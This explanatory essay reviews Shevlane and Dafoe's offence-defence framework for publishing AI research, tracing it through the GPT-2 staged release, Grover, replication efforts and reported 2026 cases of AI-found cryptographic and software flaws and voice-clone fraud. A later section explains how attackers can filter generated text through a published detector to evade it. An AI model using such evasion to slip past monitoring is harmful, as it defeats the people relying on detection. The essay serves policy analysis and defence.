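# Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

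## The 2019 dispute over releasing GPT-2

Most scientific research does far more good than harm, and scientists routinely publish it. A few fields, such as virology, cryptography and nuclear engineering, also produce results that people could use to hurt others, and researchers in those fields have long argued about what to share, with whom and when. AI researchers have had a similar argument since 2019.

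In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), then both at the University of Oxford, tried to clarify that argument by asking whether publishing AI research gives more help to attackers, who would deliberately use it to do harm, or to defenders, who would use it to prevent that harm. They wanted to estimate the *security value of disclosure*, which is how far sharing a piece of knowledge lowers or raises the harm from misuse. The measure excludes every other benefit of openness, including faster science and economic growth, so research with a negative security value may still be worth publishing. They tentatively concluded that publishing probably does less for security in AI than in computer security, and that in a significant fraction of cases it makes misuse worse.

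Shevlane and Dafoe chose computer security as their comparison because AI researchers were already drawing on it. Researchers did this most clearly in the dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019 and declined to release in full.

### How security researchers disclose a flaw

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read restricted files. The program's maker, or vendor, fixes the flaw by sending users a change to the code, called a patch. Often an outsider finds the flaw before the vendor does and has to decide whom to tell.

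One policy is full disclosure, which means publishing the details at once so that potential victims know as much as potential attackers. The other is coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, after there has been time for a fix. In its guide *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between finders and vendors, distinguishes the two terms. The finder sets the timetable in "responsible" disclosure, according to CERT/CC, whereas the two sides negotiate it in coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC also considers the word "responsible" too vague.

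Security researchers wait to publish a flaw because the news would help attackers while users have no way to protect themselves. But they normally do publish it eventually. They tend to distrust "security through obscurity", their dismissive phrase for a defence that works only while attackers don't know how a system is built. This attitude goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

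### What a release of weights adds to a paper

A language model like GPT-2 is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its predictions. GPT-2 had up to 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages.

A paper explains to other specialists how to build a model like GPT-2, but they must still collect the text, pay for the computing and get the training to work. Someone who downloads the weights can skip all of this and run the model the same day. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on texts they choose, such as product reviews or propaganda. The developer cannot monitor what they do or recall the copies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay critical of plans to regulate advanced AI, argues that anyone who has the full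 model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service.

OpenAI was breaking with a norm among machine-learning researchers, who in 2019 expected each other to share their work. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote that early leaders of the field had created this norm on purpose, so that others could check each advance and build on it. The think tank CNAS republished part of her article as *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

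### OpenAI's four releases

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, showed samples of fluent text from GPT-2 and listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

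OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it named the approach *staged release*, which meant publishing successively larger versions with time between them to look for harm.

| 2019 | Size of model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
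| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a template contract for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

The company first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From May it also shared the two largest versions privately with partners working on security and on society's preparedness. This gave those partners a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does.

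By August, the partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector of generated text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. A filter that is 95% accurate would mislabel 50,000 of every million posts, compared with 1,000 for one that is 99.9% accurate.

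In November OpenAI released the full model and reported what it had learned over nine months. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was not enough to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far, only some discussion of spam and phishing, but it conceded that it could not know of every threat and that a motivated group could build its own model.

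This is thin evidence for either side. OpenAI could notice only misuse that left traces, and it had just explained how hard machine-written text is to spot. There was also no comparison case in which the full model was released in February. People who worked on the release still disagree about it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reported. He feared that the new account inclined the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible proof of immediate danger.

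### Two essays on secrecy

The online magazine The Gradient carried the early debate in two essays published two weeks apart. On 19 February, Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, argued for full release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, like the atom bomb, and deceptive ones, like doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deception loses most of its force once people expect it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few viewers knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage in thirty years because everybody has heard of it.

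This is the logic of full disclosure, with public scepticism taking the place of the patch. It is a good argument for telling people that machines can now write convincing prose, but less clearly one for releasing the weights, since people had already learned this from OpenAI's announcement and wide newspaper coverage. Zhang answered that working tools reach people whom research blogs never will. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, pointing out that its showcase story about unicorns gave them one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

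Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied on 3 March in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Somebody had flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, and the fraud was discovered because the comments were so similar. A model like GPT-2 could write each one differently. Zelikman argued that the ways people might adapt all had drawbacks. Verifying every user would end anonymity on a site, listening only to trusted people would lead to echo chambers, and writing at greater length would help only until models could do the same. He thought Photoshop was a poor precedent because people have never relied on pictures to communicate the way they rely on language.

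Zelikman expected a copy of the model to appear online within months, and noted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain could pay for their own. He thought withholding the model still gave lawmakers some time and allowed a debate on a fairly harmless example.

### Giving defenders the attack

Security researchers routinely build attacks in order to study them, a practice they call threat modelling. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used the same idea to defend the release of Grover, a model his team had built that writes fake news and can also detect it. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient in July 2019, he argued that attackers would use the strongest generator they could get, so defenders needed a strong one to practise on. He also argued that a locked-down demonstration would either fail to stop misuse or get in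 the way of research on defences.

In practice the team was more careful than its argument might suggest. It published the code and the smaller models, but at first gave the largest model's weights only to research groups that applied, more than 30 of them by July, and made them public some months later. Zellers disliked the vetting because it was slow and followed rules his team had made up alone. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage releasing attacks before matching defences existed. He also argued for publishing partly because Grover was weak. It could not yet write news of human quality, and an attacker would need a lot of human labour to make its articles convey the intended message. That reason will stop applying as models improve, even though researchers will have a greater need to study strong attacks.

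Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, later came to the same position. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that he at first criticised OpenAI on the ground that such models were not dangerous. In September 2019 his own team described a model slightly larger than GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, in Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), *CTRL*, and published its weights in full. By then he accepted that the models carried dangers and saw this as a reason for openness. Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, explicitly drew the comparison with information security: "Similar to information security research, it is necessary for these tools to be accessible". Before the release, Salesforce had consulted outside ethics advisers and experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies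 and researchers together.

### Whether attackers could build it anyway

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to show that attackers could build GPT-2 themselves, so that withholding it would hamper only everyone else. After OpenAI's August release, they trained and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They thought OpenAI's delay depended on replication being hard, and they had shown that it was not. Like Zellers, they added that such models were the best available tool for countering generated text.

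Others had reached similar figures. Zellers gave $35,000 as the cost of training the largest Grover. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training GPT-2 from its size in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The earlier GPT had taken 8 graphics processors running for a month, so a model ten times larger should take 80, at a rental cost of about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard concluded that $100,000 would be a trivial expense for a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, but more than many of the people who might resist the campaign could afford.

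The students' demonstration is good evidence that competent people with money could replicate GPT-2, but weaker evidence that attackers in general could. They worked from Grover's published code, could keep most of its settings, and used computing donated by Google. Replication was therefore easy partly because another team had already published its code. A copy may also perform worse than the original. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own version on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He then found that it performed much worse than OpenAI's, and in August there was still no public model of that size. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released the full version.

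Replication does get easier with time, though. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for about $20. Withholding a model of this kind delays its spread, and the practical question is what defenders can do in the meantime.

### How long to wait

In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan pointed out that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month, and asked why OpenAI needed several months. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had named a date.

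Howard used the same analogy to defend waiting. A *zero-day* is an attack through a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix, and he did not want AI researchers to get used to surprising the public in the same way. He thought a delay of a couple of months would be useful. He still could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model, because publishing would bring misuse sooner, but withholding would leave fewer defences and less public understanding.

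In software, the month's delay before a flaw is published gives the vendor time to write a patch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out in February 2019 that OpenAI had no vendor to warn about GPT-2. The weakness lay in society at large, so the public had to be told, and no fixed period of silence would reduce the danger. The group also complained that OpenAI had set no date for a full release, an objection that lost much of its force when OpenAI released the full model that November. The point about the vendor still stands. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI adopted the practice for flaws it finds in other firms' software, where there is a vendor to tell. With a language model, the waiting time is used to research possible harms, which according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) generally takes weeks or months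 and sometimes years.

OpenAI took the idea of a responsible delay from computer security, and its critics took nearly all their arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that the critics' arguments often make sense for software, where knowing about a flaw is most of what a programmer needs to fix it. They doubted that anyone had checked whether the same was true of AI. The EFF had noticed that the vulnerability was society itself and concluded that the public should be told. But a society is much harder to fix than a program, and if people who learn of a threat can do little about it, publishing may help attackers more than defenders.

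## The 2020 framework for judging whom a publication helps

Shevlane and Dafoe posted their paper in December 2019 and presented it at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New York in February 2020. They asked whether disclosing research that people could use to cause harm increases or reduces that harm on balance.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse, not accidents or indirect effects such as unemployment or military instability. They offered their analysis as just one input to publication policy, since it ignores the other benefits of openness.

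The central idea comes from international relations, where scholars compare how easy it is to attack and to defend with a technology such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe applied this comparison to knowledge, using the term *offence-defence balance of knowledge* for whether sharing an item of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They had two forerunners. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that publishing software code helps defenders, because flaws are hard to hide and outsiders help to fix them, whereas an army learns little from publishing the location of its landmines. In 2010 Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel studied when governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as the weak points of nuclear power plants. They found that the answer depends on how likely the terrorists are to know the information already and how well the government can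 use openness to get weaknesses fixed.

### What an attacker gains

A publication makes little difference to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls *counterfactual possession*. They might make the discovery independently, if they have the necessary expertise and resources, or get it from other attackers. Where attackers share readily, one capable group can supply many others that could not have made the discovery themselves.

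Attackers who lack the knowledge gain from a publication only if they can find it, understand it and put it to use. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *absorption and application capacity* and divide it into three parts:

- **Receptiveness** is whether attackers read and understand research at all, which depends partly on where and how researchers present it.
- **Sufficiency** is how much of what an attack requires is in the publication. Some publications contain everything, and others are useless without heavy investment and further know-how.
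- **Transferability** is how easily one side can convert knowledge meant for the other. A spammer who has a published spam detector, for instance, can rewrite a message until it passes.

### What a defender gains

Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be about to discover it themselves, in which case publication helps them little. A warning about an obvious danger is also of little use. Warnings help most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one an attacker will find. Defenders, too, must be able to understand and apply what they read.

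The next factor is how many more people or organisations will work on a fix because of the publication. Their work may still fail if no good fix exists. A superficial weakness in a system is easier to remove than a fundamental one. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

A good fix helps only if it reaches the people at risk. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but a new kind of door lock protects only the people who buy and fit it. Changing social habits can be even harder.

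Shevlane and Dafoe did not say how to weigh or combine these factors, except that a larger potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad. Two careful people could therefore work through the list and disagree. But anyone who claims that openness helps defence would at least have to name the defenders and explain what they could do with the knowledge.

### The Goldilocks zone

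A publication most helps people who can apply its findings but could not have discovered them on their own. The paper calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends upwards to include almost every expert. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". If a publication includes a finished attack program that takes almost no skill to run, the zone extends downwards. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for novices who use other people's hacking tools.

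An AI publication often combines several kinds of knowledge, each of which helps a different group. A new scientific insight most helps very capable teams that could almost have reached it on their own. Code helps weaker teams more, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Model weights most help people who cannot afford the training. By this reasoning, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 mainly slowed people who could not afford to train a copy.

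Withholding code or tools hinders weaker defenders as well as weaker attackers. The protection may also be temporary, because publishing a paper without code often prompts someone else to write it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers could make a release more useful for defence by putting extra work into protective tools and publishing them, or by sharing some material only among scientists.

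### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a discovery does less harm to security if attackers would make it themselves. But they say researchers should ignore the prospect that another research group will soon publish the same result, and the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

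Suppose five laboratories can each publish a dangerous method, but all five would prefer it to stay unpublished. Each can correctly reason that withholding the method would achieve nothing while the other four are free to publish. So all five publish, and their expectation that others would publish comes true because they all acted on it. A long series of papers can do the same damage if each author argues that one more small step makes no difference.

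Shevlane and Dafoe also advised researchers to judge a whole line of research rather than a single paper. One objection to withholding GPT-2 was that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Within months, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL could take instructions such as the title of an article.

The rule has a drawback, though. If one laboratory withholds a result and a rival publishes the same result a month later, withholding it gains only a month's delay, and defenders may have lost the chance to study it early. The rule also requires researchers to disregard something true about what will happen. Later critics of restrictions made this their test, which they called marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what is already possible.

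The rule makes sense for a conference or professional body writing norms, since such a body can influence many researchers at once. It is less convincing for a laboratory whose rivals have already rejected the norm. The laboratory has no more control over its rivals' publications than over an attacker's own discoveries, so it is hard to see why it should count one and ignore the other.

### Why fields differ in their secrecy

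With software flaws, most of the factors favour disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw unaided, because flaws are in constant supply and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe endorsed only coordinated disclosure.

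Publishing research that helps people make a dangerous virus is easier to justify if doctors could develop a treatment reasonably soon than if no vaccine is likely to follow. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. Drones are difficult to defend against because they can strike a target such as an oil facility at many points and from many directions. Guards cannot simply block their path, and Shevlane and Dafoe knew of no cheap and effective defence.

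In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze was following the custom of computer security, where publishing a flaw normally gets it repaired, but people would have had to change locks by hand all over the world.

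Uranium enrichment is the paper's most extreme example. If scientists had published this research in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities without becoming better able to protect their own. Centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better bunkers, and planning for a nuclear attack requires some basic facts, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, but not instructions for making a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe conceded that nuclear weapons may also deter attacks, which makes the example less clear-cut.

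These are illustrations, and the authors did not measure how much harm disclosure had caused or prevented in any field. The examples still show that a policy that works for software can fail elsewhere.

### Whether there is one balance to find

An essay on the blog The Course Correct calls the idea of a single offence-defence balance a misconception. The essay is about military conflict and defensive technology, and it defines the balance as the attacker's cost compared with the defender's. In one example, a country must spend three times as much to seize half of its neighbour's territory as the neighbour must spend to stop it. If the invader wants all of the territory, the defenders are spread thin and the costs may be equal. The balance therefore changes with the attacker's aim, even when the weapons are the same. A defence that works against one enemy can also make another more dangerous.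 The essay gives the example of a sealed border, which keeps out an army but also removes a third country's fear that its biological weapons would spread back to it.

Shevlane and Dafoe avoid much of this objection. They defined the balance for a particular item of knowledge in an existing context and recommended comparing different forms of release, so they can say that a paper favours defenders while the model's weights favour attackers. But the same paper, released in the same form, may help a bank against thieves and also help a government against dissidents. They would give more weight to the larger harm, but they did not explain how to add up gains and losses across different conflicts. They also assumed that one can tell attackers from defenders, which is difficult with an intelligence agency that both attacks and defends.

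### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government but did not publish their methods, the exact dates of discovery or the names of the affected algorithms.

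This knowledge was found by AI, but it is not AI research in Shevlane and Dafoe's sense, because publishing it would help people break codes rather than build AI systems. It cannot confirm or refute their verdict on AI, but it offers a test of the framework and of the premise that fixes in computing spread quickly.

Independent discovery is a serious possibility, because two companies succeeded separately. Their statement pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, though she supported caution in disclosing them. But nobody outside the companies can say how long an adversary would need, and a delay of a few years would be valuable.

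Using the findings seems to take considerable resources. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Axios reported on 6 December that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power (reposted by interstice, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). If so, the Goldilocks zone contains governments that have the computers and mathematicians to carry out an attack but not the AI models that found it. Publishing the methods would help precisely these governments. Axios added that US intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, in which case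 withholding it would achieve nothing.

Fortunately for defenders, a fix exists. *Post-quantum cryptography*, a set of newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers, relies on different mathematics, and the companies reported that the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had already said that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was in the middle of changing them.

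Spreading the fix is much harder. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and automatic updates will bring it to many more people. But under Britain's timetable, even the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported that US agencies have until 2035 to finish, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned delay could mean costly hardware replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems and still expect to need until the first half of 2027. The NSA also believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and no upgrade can protect a message already copied. The problem therefore resembles Blaze's master keys more than an ordinary software flaw.

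Secrecy can also harm defenders. The NSA and two other US agencies announced on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but they did not say which algorithms were affected. Soghoian (2026) reported in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the head of the internet company Cloudflare then advised people to assume that both main families of web encryption were affected, while another expert inferred from official guidance that the problem might be narrower. Soghoian feared a rushed migration that would cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline.

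Defenders do not need the attack method to switch algorithms, so the companies had good reason to withhold it. It is less clear whether to name the algorithms. Naming them would help defenders decide which systems to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about software flaws into working attacks, and attackers might be able to use a clue about cryptography in the same way.

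Anthropic did publish other cryptographic results when the stakes were lower. In July it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks did not affect systems in use. On 30 November it released four papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper gave a new method of attack for quantum computers that do not yet exist, and the other three supported the standards' security. Shevlane and Dafoe meant their framework to be usable for a field, a subfield or a single publication. Here, a single verdict on all of cryptography would have been too coarse, because the results differed so much in what an attacker could do with them.

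### How quickly software flaws get fixed

Replacing cryptography is unusually slow, so ordinary software flaws are a fairer test of the premise for computing as a whole. AI began finding these flaws in large numbers in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding flaws, so that defenders could use it first. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, because finding them was no longer the main difficulty.

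At that point software makers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic itself had reported. A patch took two weeks on average, consistent with what Shevlane and Dafoe assumed, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The count was taken early in the 90 days that Anthropic allows before disclosure, and it probably missed some unannounced patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, still found the low number strange and criticised the company for withholding details. The security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the data after five months, although it agreed that such models are very useful for finding flaws.

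Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, reported that the year's total for flaws of all kinds had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. They also described a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations that suggested hurried patches were breaking things.

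Small projects have the least capacity to respond. In *Myths in R2Land*, a developer who writes as pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 flaw reports in one email. He found no false alarms among them. He maintains the project, a code-analysis tool, alone as a hobby, and its rules call for fixing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours.

AI can write patches too, but about half of them failed in research that Bressers (2026) discussed in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Many companies also take weeks or months to install a patch after disclosure, as Alspach (2026) noted in October in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*.

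So far attackers do not seem to have taken much advantage of the backlog. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws found by AI. A VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is encouraging, but the figure covers only the first few months and only the attacks that somebody noticed.

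Shevlane and Dafoe's premise still holds fairly well for a single flaw in a well-staffed project. It is much less reliable when thousands of flaws arrive at once, because the number of people who must check and repair them has not grown as fast. The gap Shevlane and Dafoe saw between AI and software may therefore be smaller now, but only because software has become harder to defend.

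## Why the authors expected publication to protect less in AI than in software

Shevlane and Dafoe called their analysis of AI preliminary. They argued tentatively that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security. They did not specify the fraction. They were more confident in the comparison, concluding that publication at least appears to do less for security in AI than in software.

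Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. They also doubted that detecting machine-made content would solve this problem, and they thought defenders would sometimes already know what was published, while many attackers would not.

### Patching a social habit

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone he thought was his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, said criminals had used AI software to imitate the boss's voice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

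Shevlane and Dafoe saw the weakness here as people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. The habit is useful and nearly universal, so nobody can remove it with a software update. They expected AI to exploit many weaknesses of this kind, because it automates activities that used to require a person, such as holding a conversation or playing poker. A program can therefore take a person's place on the phone, on social media or at an online bank. Warning the public has a drawback too, since people who learn to doubt what they read may also doubt what is true.

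There was little evidence of such frauds in 2019. The security firm Symantec told BBC News that it knew of three cases involving what seemed to be faked voices of chief executives. When a writer for Bitdefender, another security company, asked for details, Symantec could not confirm who the victims were or why they believed the voices were fake. Shevlane and Dafoe also did not trace the software in the energy company's case to any published research, so the case illustrates a weakness that AI can exploit but doesn't show that publication made things worse.

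The FBI has since published better figures. In its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), it counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, a US organisation for older people. But the frauds most like the 2019 call made up a small part of the total. Businesses lost just over $30 million to AI-assisted *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. That figure, which covers AI-written emails as well as cloned voices, is about 1% of the $3.05 billion businesses lost to all such fraud. Families reported losing about $5 million to calls that imitated a relative in distress.

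These figures are probably too low, since many victims never report a fraud and others don't realise that AI was involved. Even so, six years after the energy company's call, cloned voices did not seem to be a leading cause of fraud losses.

### Whether the fixes are expensive

Companies can defend against a faked executive simply by having an employee call the supposed requester back before paying, using a number from the company's own records. In January 2026, the Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 465 people who manage corporate payments, mostly in the United States (AFP, 2026). It found that 94% of their organisations verified transfers this way, and that 63% of respondents rated the practice very effective and none rated it ineffective. Only 42% of organisations used a passcode known to both sides.

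Respondents were judging their own controls, so their answers are weak evidence that the controls work. But there is good reason to expect calling back to work against cloned voices, because the employee does not have to decide whether the first call sounded real, and a more convincing fake therefore does not help the criminal. The procedure also protects against ordinary fraudulent emails, so companies did not have to invent it for AI.

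One respondent described colleagues who tried to confirm a client's new bank details by ringing the number in the fraudster's email. The company kept its money only because two things went wrong with the payments. Its system failed to update the details correctly, so the first payment went to the right account, and the fraudulent account could not accept the second.

Some companies have gone further. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), the former treasurer Sumit Advani recalled a faked wire payment request sent over the messaging service Slack. Afterwards, his company made new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. This takes more time than a phone call, but far less work than replacing every lock in a building.

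Individuals are harder to protect because no finance department sets rules for them. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, described fake emergency calls to older people she knew. A neighbour lost $15,000. Her family then agreed on code words, which are free but must be arranged before a call comes. Several participants relied on the telephone to deal with the US Social Security Administration because they could not easily use visual checks. If agencies stop trusting voices, these people may lose the method that works best for them.

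Shevlane and Dafoe were right that nobody can patch the habit of trusting a voice, but companies found that they could instead stop accepting a voice as authorisation for a payment. Shevlane and Dafoe did write that institutions or changes in behaviour could counter many AI misuses, but they probably overestimated how expensive this solution would be for a business.

To adopt a call-back rule, a finance department needs to know that criminals can fake voices, but it does not need the model or the code. The rule therefore does not make publishing speech research more useful to defenders. An easy defence like this reduces the damage that a publication can do, but it is not a benefit of the publication.

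### Detecting what a machine made

A model that produces fake text can also help researchers recognise it, which was part of the case for releasing the news-writing model Grover. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that attackers can use detectors as well. Grover's developers had run its articles through their detector and discarded those it detected. The detector was worse at recognising the remaining articles until the developers retrained it on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe compared this retraining to a vaccine.

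This kind of filtering takes little effort. If a detector catches 95% of a model's output, as OpenAI's did with GPT-2, an attacker has to generate about 20 texts for each one that passes. The defender has to obtain enough of the new texts to retrain the detector, and the attacker can then filter again. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. It complicates their suggestion that researchers could favour defence by publishing protective tools, since attackers can also use a detector to test their attacks.

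People can't replace a good detector of AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners 16 short scam calls, half spoken by AI voices and half by people using the same scripts. The listeners identified the speaker correctly only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices could reproduce, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

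The experiment was small, with only two AI voices and two human ones. The human speakers read scripts with hesitations written in, which may have made them sound artificial. The AI voices were generic commercial ones, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise a fake of someone they know. It does show that listening for an unnatural voice is poor protection. Bhatti and colleagues also cite earlier research in which automated detectors had weaknesses similar to those of human listeners.

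Even an accurate detector may be impractical. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that to catch the 2019 call, somebody would have had to monitor phone conversations, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time about both real and fake voices, and one call in 10,000 is fake. Among a million calls, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 10,000 genuine calls, so roughly 99% of its warnings would be wrong.

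Companies have been slow to buy such systems. Only 17% of the organisations in AFP's survey used AI of any kind against payment fraud. Most respondents attributed its limited use to immature technology, cost or their reliance on existing controls and banks. Those who used it reported getting better at detecting deepfakes, meaning faked audio or video of real people. Six percent of respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident, and 40% could not tell whether they had experienced one. So far, these results support Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about detection. But detection matters less for payments than they supposed, because a company can check the request without knowing whether the voice was real.

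### Who would have the knowledge anyway

A common argument for publishing GPT-2 was that governments planning disinformation could build their own model. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that some could, but objected to judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others have less money and expertise. Whether attackers could manage without a publication also depends on what it contains. Many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but few outside the field could have come up with the paper's original idea.

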